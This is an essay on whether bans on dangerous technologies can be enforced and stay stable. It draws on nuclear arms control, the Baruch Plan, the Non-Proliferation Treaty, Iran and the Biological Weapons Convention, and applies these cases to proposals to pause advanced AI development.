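# Whether a ban on dangerous technology can hold, and how to survive the transition if it cannot

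## What it means for a ban to fail

A ban on a technology is a rule that forbids people to develop or possess it. States have agreed to ban biological and chemical weapons and have phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientists and campaigners have proposed bans on other technologies, including nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). A pause is a ban meant to end on a set date or once some condition is met.

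The usual objection to such proposals is that the ban would not last. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw no "meaningful enforcement mechanism" to stop them.

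That argument contains two objections, which need different remedies. A ban is *unenforceable* when the parties cannot detect violations, or cannot stop the ones they detect. It is *unstable* when the parties come to prefer breaking it, or when it weakens as circumstances change. Suppose two states ban a weapon that can only be built in a factory visible from orbit. Each could detect and bomb the other's factory, so the ban is enforceable, but it is unstable if either state could later decide that the weapon is worth a conflict. A ban on a pathogen could have the sincere support of every government and still be unenforceable, because none of them can find the one private laboratory that is growing it.

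Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, describes three ways an agreement to restrain AI could fail. Signatories might violate it secretly. They might break it openly once that became convenient, to gain an advantage over those who keep it. Or some countries might never sign, and the rest might be unable to compel them. Better inspection helps with secret violations, but it does much less about a government that announces its withdrawal, and a country that never signed has no duty to let inspectors in.

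### What a ban can forbid

A ban may forbid knowledge (such as research on a pathogen), a material such as enriched uranium, the equipment for making the technology, the finished product, or only a particular use of it. The target largely determines how hard violations are to detect.

A nuclear test is a conspicuous use of the technology. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, observes that in 1961 a few advanced technologies trained on Soviet test sites might have detected a violation of a test ban, and that a test either happens or it does not. Violations of a ban on biological weapons are harder to identify because the rules permit defensive work but forbid offensive work, and the line between the two is unclear. Some of the forbidden work could also take place in private firms. A country with a large civilian industry legally holds much of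 what a weapons programme would need, which puts it within reach of a *breakout*, a dash to the banned capability before others can respond.

The visible part of advanced AI is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems. Carlsmith considers compute a promising thing to control because the best chips come through a supply chain that depends on a few firms, and large data centres are hard to hide. Algorithms are nearly invisible because they are knowledge. He writes that the United States might confirm that China was building no new data centres and still have little idea whether a secret state project was improving its algorithms on uncounted hardware. He also finds the surveillance that could detect such a project frightening in itself.

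A ban on equipment alone lets research continue, but a ban on research is hard to verify because outsiders can barely observe it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict both research and chips. It acknowledges that the agreement might still fail because of countries that don't join or secret projects run by states that do.

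### Four conditions for a ban that lasts

A ban can last only if others can detect violations and respond in time, the response harms the violator more than cheating benefits it, and all of this stays true as the technology gets cheaper.

*Verification* means checking that other parties comply, using methods from satellite photographs to inspectors counting missiles. It is never perfect. The foreword to Krass's study of the subject for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute accepts this and raises the question of how much evasion would matter militarily. American officials used a similar standard to defend the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* describes the aim as detecting any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Other governments also have to believe the evidence. Roberts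 recalls that the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia but failed to make the case, and many American allies concluded that Washington could not keep its evidence straight.

The *response window* is the time between when others detect a breakout and when it becomes decisive. In inspection theory, *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a related "critical time", the longest inspectors can take to detect a violation if the agreement is to meet its purpose. If a weapons programme is discovered five years before its first weapon, others have time to try diplomacy, then sanctions, then rearmament, but if it is discovered only a month before, they have almost no time for any of these.

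How quickly members can respond to a defection also affects an agreement's stability. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses the objection that states would have too much to gain by defecting from an AI agreement. The paper grants that an agreement built on verification can look fragile because a member could abandon it suddenly. But the other members would see this and could immediately abandon it too, so the defector would gain only a short lead and have less reason to defect.

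Detection and speed still achieve little if the violator suffers no consequences. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made the classic argument in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection does not deter a violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. A year later, as Roberts recounts, Iklé found most of the available responses weak. International condemnation soon fades. A "restorative" response, in which the injured country rebuilds what the treaty had made it give up, puts both sides back where they would have been without a treaty, so the violator may end up no worse off. Punishment has to go beyond that, and it leaves the injured country with higher defence spending and a sharper arms race.

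When a treaty has many members, there is also the question of which of them will respond to a violation, since it may threaten only the violator's neighbours. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states took little interest in North Korea's breach of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's conduct. A Deep Cuts working paper on arms control, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran, calls the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes.

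A ban can meet all these criteria when governments sign it and still fail ten years later. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of AI performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a leader who had paused in a little over two years. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, though AI systems that do research could speed up that progress. Either way, a limit on the number of chips would have to tighten steadily to keep forbidding the same level of AI performance.

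### The simplest test of deterrence

Detection and punishment fit into one inequality. Let G be what a party gains by cheating undetected and L what it loses if caught, both measured against complying, and let p be the chance that others catch it. Complying is then worth zero and cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. Cheating does not pay when

p > G / (G + L).

Avenhaus (2004) derives the same condition in *Applications of Inspection Games*, stated as a ceiling on the chance of escaping detection. If the gain from cheating is G = 10 and the penalty is L = 30, the chance of detection p must exceed 10/40, or 25%, to deter cheating. If the technology becomes three times as valuable, G rises to 30 and the threshold rises to 30/60, or 50%, so catching one cheat in three is no longer enough. To bring the threshold back to 25%, the parties would have to raise the penalty to 90.

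Iklé's point also follows from the inequality. If the response merely restores the old balance, L is zero and the threshold is 100%, so no inspection system can make cheating a losing bet. Doubt about the response raises the threshold too, but by less. Suppose, with the original figures, that a violator sees only an even chance that anyone will act if he is caught, and that he keeps his gain of 10 if nobody does. He then loses 10 on average when caught, instead of 30, and the threshold doubles to 50% although the inspectors are as good as before.

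In one version of Avenhaus's model, inspections produce false alarms, which harm both sides. When everyone complies with the ban, false alarms are all that inspections produce, so the inspector is tempted to stop. Once he stops, cheating becomes worthwhile again, so steady compliance is not an equilibrium. It becomes one if the inspector always inspects and credibly announces beforehand how sensitive the checks will be.

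Monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating can still miss most attempts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two rival countries. In his example, a country gains 0.7 from a successful breakout and loses 1.5 if caught in time, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to remove the incentive to cheat. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says that he has no evidence to guide the values he puts on survival and control, but the 32% threshold depends only on the ratio between the gain and the loss. A leader might still try after misjudging the odds, or because they care about something the model leaves out, and at that level of monitoring the attempt would succeed about 68% of the time.

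### Two games

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) denies that the AI race has this structure, but gives a numerical example to explain the view it rejects. In the example, two developers get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race, while one who races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each developer gets more by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0), so both race. A promise alone would not change these payoffs, so a ban would need verification and penalties.

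In a *stag hunt*, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The example above becomes a stag hunt if the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because racing alone is itself dangerous. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival who holds back, but racing is still the best reply to one who races. Carlsmith thinks the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, may be like this, because a catastrophe would destroy the winner too. Suspicion is then enough to make a ban fail, because with these payoffs a party does better by holding back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will. Verification helps mainly by providing that confidence. It cannot help with a government that thinks the danger is imaginary, which Carlsmith warns may race regardless.

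### A broken ban can still be worth having

A ban on a dangerous technology fails when somebody builds the technology before the world has a stable way of living with it. The period from then until the world finds one is the *dangerous transition*. People then have to ask how to survive the transition as well as how to prevent it.

A ban that someone will break can still be useful. Roberts counts more than 30 arms control measures that the United States joined in the four decades after Iklé wrote. Some states signed such agreements intending to cheat, but many others complied.

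Keeping a dangerous technology rare has value even when nobody can eliminate it. Suppose each holder of a weapon independently has a 1% chance of using it in any year. The chance that at least one holder uses it that year is about 5% with five holders and about 39% with fifty. If five states broke a ban and forty-five kept it, the ban would look like a failure in the newspapers, but it would still have removed most of that danger.

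Delay can be valuable for similar reasons. Carlsmith measures the harm of waiting for safe superintelligence by the risks it might remove. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence eliminated both, an extra year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which loss one counts. He thinks early safety research could easily achieve this for some years, but he is much less sure that a pause could last for decades.

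Amodei has moved in this direction. In January he allowed for "a slight moderation" in the pace of AI. By September he was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow how fast they improve their models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" spent on making AI systems safe could greatly reduce the risk. He did not ask for a halt, and he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Carlsmith shares this worry. He thinks restraint could do more harm than good if it binds democracies while authoritarian states use the time to catch up.

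## Atomic weapons: the Baruch Plan and the treaty that followed

In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, and the American government had to decide what to propose to it. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, led a committee that gave the question to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, chaired the group. Its best-known member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants wrote what is now called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

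In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the simplest design, in which nations promise not to make bombs and international inspectors check. Much of the work is the same for a power plant as for a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a government meant to do with material it lawfully held. A single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive isotope uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium, would need an estimated 300 inspectors, and they would have to check people as well as instruments. Inspectors who built nothing themselves would also fall behind the engineers they were watching, and could not search intelligently for a factory whose working principle they had never heard of. A government that suspected its rival of cheating would also have a reason to start its own secret programme.

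### One owner for the dangerous work

The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from nations. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would run the refineries, the plants that separate uranium-235 and the reactors that make plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors and eventually some power stations. Those stations would burn "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would treat to make it hard to use in a bomb.

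Inspection would then be much easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else's mine is a violation, whatever its owner says the uranium is for. The consultants called such a mine a "red light". They also wanted to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles around the world, so that a government seizing those on its own soil would gain no decisive lead and everyone else would have time to respond. They estimated that someone who diverted the fuel of one licensed power reactor would need two or three years to turn it into a small number of bombs.

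President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elder statesman who had advised earlier presidents, to present the plan. Baruch kept the ownership scheme and added penalties for violations. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he listed offences that ranged from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work, and asked for penalties as immediate and certain as governments could make them. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a penalty, so Baruch wanted no veto for violators of this agreement. He argued that there would be little time to respond, because once the Authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

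The veto may not have mattered much. Without it, the other powers could have lawfully punished the Soviet Union, but punishing a great power would still have risked war.

### Who goes first

The plan would take effect in stages. The Authority would start by surveying and taking control of raw materials, move on to the production plants, and take over work on explosives last. The United States would release its secrets in the same order. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to one year of a five-year programme. It thought the design of the bomb could wait until the final stage.

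The United States would keep its bombs through most of the transition. Baruch promised that it would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once an adequate control system was working and the penalties were in place, but he gave no date. Barnard and colleagues assured their government that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the effort collapsed during the transition, which gave the Soviet government a reason for alarm.

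Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko presented a plan that reversed Baruch's order by putting the ban first. The United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) would have outlawed making or using atomic weapons at once. According to an American government summary archived online by ICAAD, an advocacy group, states would have had to destroy their stocks within three months of ratification, and Moscow insisted on keeping its veto over any system of control. Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, a press report from July 1946, says Gromyko told a committee that the importance of inspection was "greatly exaggerated" and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

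Under the American order, the Soviet Union would open its mines and territory to foreigners while the United States still held the only bombs. If the talks then broke down, Washington would have the bombs and a survey of Soviet industry. Under the Soviet order, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own, and the large Soviet army would remain in Europe. Either order creates a *sequencing problem*, in which one side is exposed while it waits for the other to act. Diplomats can reduce the problem by dividing the exchange into smaller steps, but some steps are hard to divide, because a government cannot take back a survey or a secret after the other side backs out.

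Barnard and colleagues thought the order of steps could be negotiated later. They wrote that it might decide whether nations accepted the system, but would not affect whether the system worked. No government ever tested the system. The UN commission approved the American principles at the end of December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union abstaining, but OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947. The United States and the Soviet Union continued their own weapons programmes, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

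A better order of steps might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's history, Truman refused to give up the American arsenal without a guarantee that the Soviets could not build their own. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International control of powerful technology*, conclude more generally that support for such schemes can be "tenuous and cynical". If Stalin had already decided to have the bomb, he would have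 refused any order of steps, and the dispute over sequencing only gave him a respectable reason to do so.

### Inspection that exposes the inspected

Arms races are expensive, and rivals could often reach the same balance of power more cheaply by agreement, yet they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this mainly to the problem of monitoring, which can prevent agreement even when neither side is acting in bad faith. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show that the state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack.

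Suppose a country hides its missiles at 20 sites and feels safe from a surprise attack as long as at least five sites stay hidden from its enemy. It can then let inspectors see 15. If inspecting 12 is enough to deter cheating, an agreement is possible. If inspectors need to see 18, no level of inspection satisfies both governments, even though both would rather stop paying for missiles. More trust in the inspectors would help, and so would an inspection method that reveals less. Tougher penalties would also help, because inspectors would then need to see fewer sites.

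The Soviet position in 1946 fits this account. The Authority's geologists would have needed the right to enter any region, and their findings would also have given the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, a list of targets. This evidence is only suggestive, because Gromyko publicly complained that inspection would be useless, and Stalin's doubts about having any agreement would explain the refusal equally well.

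### A ban with five exceptions

The UN commission dissolved in 1952, and in 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Signore Galilei's blog essay *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) describes the IAEA as a much weaker body for carrying out "partial measures". The essay concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly over a dangerous technology.

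The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial ban. It took effect in 1970 and was extended indefinitely in 1995. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons, but they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections (safeguards). In return, it keeps the right to peaceful nuclear energy, including the right to enrich uranium (raise its share of uranium-235).

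The treaty relies on the arrangement that the consultants of 1946 unanimously rejected, in which nations own the dangerous plants and inspectors check what they do with them. Enrichment is no longer a clear warning, because a state may say that it is making reactor fuel. Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests why so many governments could still accept inspection. A country with a few civilian reactors reveals little of military value by opening them, while the five states that have arsenals to expose are not required to accept inspection.

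The official aim of IAEA safeguards is "timely detection", which means noticing that a state has diverted a *significant quantity* of nuclear material before the state could turn it into a weapon. A significant quantity is roughly the amount needed for one bomb, set at 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 8 kg for plutonium. The agency aims to detect a loss within about a month if the material is nearly ready for use in a bomb, and within a year if it is natural or low-enriched uranium, which needs far more work. Each state declares its stocks, and inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras.

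For a long time, IAEA inspections covered little beyond what states had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member in regular contact with the agency, had run a large secret enrichment programme. The IAEA responded with a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more kinds of sites, but states can choose whether to sign it.

Some governments have given up nuclear weapons or programmes to build them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, when the war in Angola was winding down and its white government was preparing to give up power. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine returned the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia in the 1990s in exchange for security assurances and, in Ukraine's case, fuel and money. Taiwan and South Korea dropped their programmes under pressure from the United States, on which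 they depended for protection. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after years of sanctions. Most of these decisions were made for reasons other than the treaty, but the treaty gave governments a way to prove they had carried them out. South Africa, for example, joined in 1991 and let inspectors reconstruct how much uranium it had enriched.

### North Korea leaves

The treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea joined in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of the plutonium it had made did not match their samples. North Korea announced its withdrawal the next year, but suspended the announcement a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production. When that deal collapsed, it expelled the inspectors in December 2002, declared in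 January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty immediately, and tested a bomb in October 2006.

North Korea defected openly. Inspectors had detected the problem 14 years before the test, and the final announcement gave other governments more than three and a half years to act. But attacking North Korea risked a war in which its artillery could shell Seoul, and China, which has a veto in the Security Council, opposed harsh sanctions. The Council imposed its first broad sanctions only after the test. Since detection was certain, only the penalty could have deterred North Korea. It suffered considerable penalties but kept the bomb, and its leaders evidently counted that as a gain.

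### Enforcing a ban by bombing

Governments have sometimes used force to supply the punishment missing from the treaty. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started up. The attack ended any prospect of plutonium from that reactor, but it also gave Iraq a strong reason to hide its nuclear work. Iraq then put far more money and people into the secret enrichment programme that inspectors found a decade later. Historians disagree about how close Iraq was to wanting a bomb in 1981, and therefore about whether the attack delayed the programme or did more to provoke it.

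Iran is the larger test. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, including Natanz, Fordo and Isfahan. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that Iran had by then enriched about 440 kg of uranium to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb and far above the 3.67% limit in a 2015 agreement that has since lapsed. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. Both countries attacked Iran again from 28 February 2026, and their targets included the nuclear sites. That war began with the killing of Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei.

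The bombing did lasting physical damage. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any damaged facility, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). His statement covers only the sites the agency knows about, and its inspectors have not been inside the bombed sites since the first attacks.

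They also cannot confirm where the uranium is. In July 2026 Grossi believed it was still at Iran's nuclear facilities, according to Sputnik's *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), but nobody has been able to check. The agency does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan either. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the attacks prevented the visit, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The same article rightly points out that the failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything. In November the IAEA said only that it could not rule out diversion.

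By then the dispute over inspections had taken the form that Coe and Vaynman describe. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that his country would not accept being bombed while others demanded detailed information about its materials and sites. Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* also reports his complaint that the agency had repeatedly condemned the 1981 attack on Iraq but had not condemned this one. The deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suspected that the request for inspections was meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, said in JNS's *Iran* that the country had built underground for protection from attack, not to conceal anything. These officials have obvious reasons to make such claims, but an outsider cannot easily refute them, because a tunnel that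 protects a plant from bombs also hides it from inspectors.

Iran has not left the treaty so far. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* reported in late November 2026 that Iran's parliament had registered bills for withdrawal and was waiting for the country's leaders to decide. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years.

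Together, the two cases suggest that force can delay a nuclear programme but is a poor way to enforce a lasting ban. An attacker can bomb a plant whose location it knows, but it then has to find the next one with less help from inspectors, and the government it attacked has more reason to hide it. The strikes on Iran destroyed most of its known capacity, but if Iran still has the uranium and a small working plant, other governments may now have less warning of a breakout than they had before. If the uranium is buried under rubble, the strikes delayed a breakout considerably. The public evidence does not settle which is true.

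### Nine states, and why so few

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that by the 1970s an American president might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have joined the original five.

The treaty therefore failed to hold the number of nuclear-armed states at five. But India, Israel and Pakistan never signed it, so they broke no promise, and North Korea is the only member that has left and built a bomb. Iraq, Libya and a few others cheated but did not build one. That is a good record for a treaty with about 190 members, though it somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because governments that did not want the bomb had little reason not to sign. Comparing the outcome with Kennedy's figures also makes the treaty look better, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests at the time and had reason to dwell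 on the worst case. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes that most scholars favour some non-proliferation regime but still argue about the existing one.

Physics has made atomic weapons easier to control. Barnard and colleagues thought the problem manageable because a bomb programme had to begin with uranium. They wrote that protection would have been vastly more difficult if atomic energy could be obtained from clay or iron. The separation plants of 1946 were also hard to hide because they were enormous and used huge amounts of power, but they warned that no law of nature required this. They were right to be cautious, since gas centrifuges have made enrichment compact enough for Iran to put a plant inside a mountain at Fordo.

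The physical barrier cannot explain everything, however. Germany and Japan have for decades had the industry to build bombs but have not built them, and the number of nuclear states did not jump as centrifuge technology spread. For such countries, American protection and the political consequences of breaking the treaty probably matter more than technical difficulty. Difficulty still helps indirectly, because a programme that takes years gives allies time to notice it and apply pressure, as the United States did with Taiwan and South Korea.

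Terrorist groups, by contrast, have signed no treaty and have no alliance to lose. They have not built a bomb mostly because they cannot make the fissile material or steal enough of it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an easily made bomb removes this obstacle.

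## Two bans broken in secret: biological weapons and CFC-11

North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a party can also break a ban while claiming to keep it. Secret violations can have very different outcomes. The Soviet Union belonged to the treaty against biological weapons and spent almost two decades developing and making them. Other governments learned the extent of the programme only when one of its scientists defected. After 2012, factories in China and perhaps elsewhere secretly made CFC-11, a banned gas that destroys ozone. Scientists detected the change in the atmosphere and reported it in 2018, and by 2019 emissions had returned to their earlier level.

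### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It forbids members to develop, produce or keep biological weapons, whereas the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use. Members may hold germs and toxins for peaceful purposes such as medicine or defence, but only "of types and in quantities" that those purposes justify.

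The convention created no organisation to carry out inspections. A member that suspects another of a violation can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation. Governments accepted this partly because they did not think they were giving up much. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. Germs act slowly and drift with the wind, and his advisers doubted that they added much to a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union would not have agreed to inspections on its territory in any case.

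The Soviet government evidently valued the weapons more. Soon after signing, it enlarged a programme that dated from the 1920s. By 1974 it had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and drugs as cover for weapons work. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its peak. Estimates for the whole programme, including the military laboratories, reach about 60,000. Historians dispute some of Alibek's claims, but other participants and surviving documents confirm that the programme was enormous. It continued until about 1992, some 17 years after the treaty took effect.

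Some Soviet officials apparently assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports of continuing weapons research. Inspections might therefore have reassured Moscow as well as exposing Soviet violations, since the United States had no convincing way to prove that it had ended its own weapons program.

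### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city with a closed military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the laboratory, and the United States raised the matter in March 1980, during the convention's first review conference. The Soviet government kept blaming the meat. The KGB had taken the hospital records, and no foreign investigator could visit the city.

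The meat story was plausible, because livestock get anthrax and people can catch it from infected meat. When Soviet doctors presented their account in the United States in 1988, several American scientists took it seriously, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who led a team to the city in 1992. The team reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the laboratory. Livestock had died farther out along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. Tissue samples that local pathologists had hidden from the KGB showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. The team concluded that the laboratory had accidentally released anthrax.

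It had taken 15 years to establish the cause of dozens of deaths in a large city. Even if the Soviet Union had admitted to a leak immediately, that would not have proved that it had broken the treaty, because members may study anthrax to make vaccines. The dispute would then have been about how much anthrax the laboratory was growing, and why.

### Why laboratories are hard to judge

Inspectors in biology often have little to go on except a guess about what a government intends, which is what the American consultants of 1946 wanted to avoid with uranium. A vaccine maker keeps dangerous germs and grows them in equipment that could also serve a weapons programme. A defence laboratory that tests protective masks has to understand the attacks they should stop. Germs also multiply, so a government doesn't need a large stockpile that inspectors could find and count.

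The number of innocent laboratories makes the problem worse. Suppose a country has 10,000 biological laboratories, ten of which do illegal work, and inspections flag 90% of the guilty ones and 5% of the innocent ones. Inspecting them all would catch nine of the ten but also raise about 500 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the alarms would be real. A government accused on that evidence could reasonably claim that the flagged laboratory was a false alarm.

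Inspectors can do better if they have enough access. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave UN inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in Iraq. They found that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. It disclosed much more a month later, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Few governments would accept such inspections unless they had just lost a war.

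### What the defectors revealed

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Western intelligence agencies had suspected the Soviet military laboratories for years, but Pasechnik told them that a supposedly civilian organisation was doing much of the work. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private. In January 1991 their experts visited several Biopreparat sites, where they saw suspicious equipment and got evasive answers. Alibek, who had helped deceive those visitors, left for the United States the following year and described the programme in far more detail.

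By then the Soviet Union had collapsed. In early 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. In May he told a newspaper that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits stopped in the mid-1990s, before foreign experts had seen inside the main Russian military laboratories. Russian officials later again denied that there had been an offensive programme. In recent years the US State Department has assessed that Russia has an offensive programme again, which Russia denies.

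Defectors supplied the evidence that satellites and spies had missed, but no treaty can rely on defectors. If the Soviet programme averaged 20,000 staff over the 16 years before Pasechnik left, it accumulated about 320,000 person-years of work before a senior insider revealed it. At that rate, a secret project with 200 staff would run for 1,600 years before an insider revealed it. One case cannot establish a rate, and people might talk sooner in a freer country, since most Soviet employees knew little and could not travel. But a small project has fewer people who might talk, which is worrying because a small project might be enough to develop a biological weapon.

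Detection also brought little punishment. Washington and London kept quiet in public because they wanted Gorbachev to succeed and did not want to endanger other arms agreements. After 1991, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to do peaceful research. That was probably wise, since they might otherwise have sold their skills, but the episode would not deter a future violator.

### Talks that collapsed, and talks that continue

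The revelations made governments reconsider inspections. From 1995 they negotiated an addition to the convention under which members would declare relevant facilities, accept visits to check those declarations and submit to investigations when another member suspected a violation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiators argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose American defence research and drug companies' trade secrets. A review conference that December broke up without agreement after the United States tried to end the negotiations.

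The American objection resembles the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections expose more than honest members will tolerate without revealing enough to catch a violator. Biology is a hard case for their theory because a company's valuable secret may be the organism itself. But supporters of the draft could fairly reply that even a visit that could not prove guilt could make cheating slower and more expensive, and that a government that refused one would draw attention to itself.

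Members took up verification again in 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the convention. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over that decision, described it as breaking a 21-year-old deadlock, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), a report by the observer Richard Guthrie. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among the group's seven topics. Progress has been slow, with only modest headway in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

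By the end of August, delegates had agreed on the vast majority of a draft decision that would create one body for scientific advice and another for international cooperation. They had also agreed on almost all of the section on verification, but that section only sets out what later discussions might cover, and inspections are still a long way off.

The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) schedules the group's last meeting for 7–11 December 2026. Bencini was optimistic but warned that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding". CBW Events adds that individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. Because that treaty covers only use, it could support investigations after an attack but could not forbid a secret programme.

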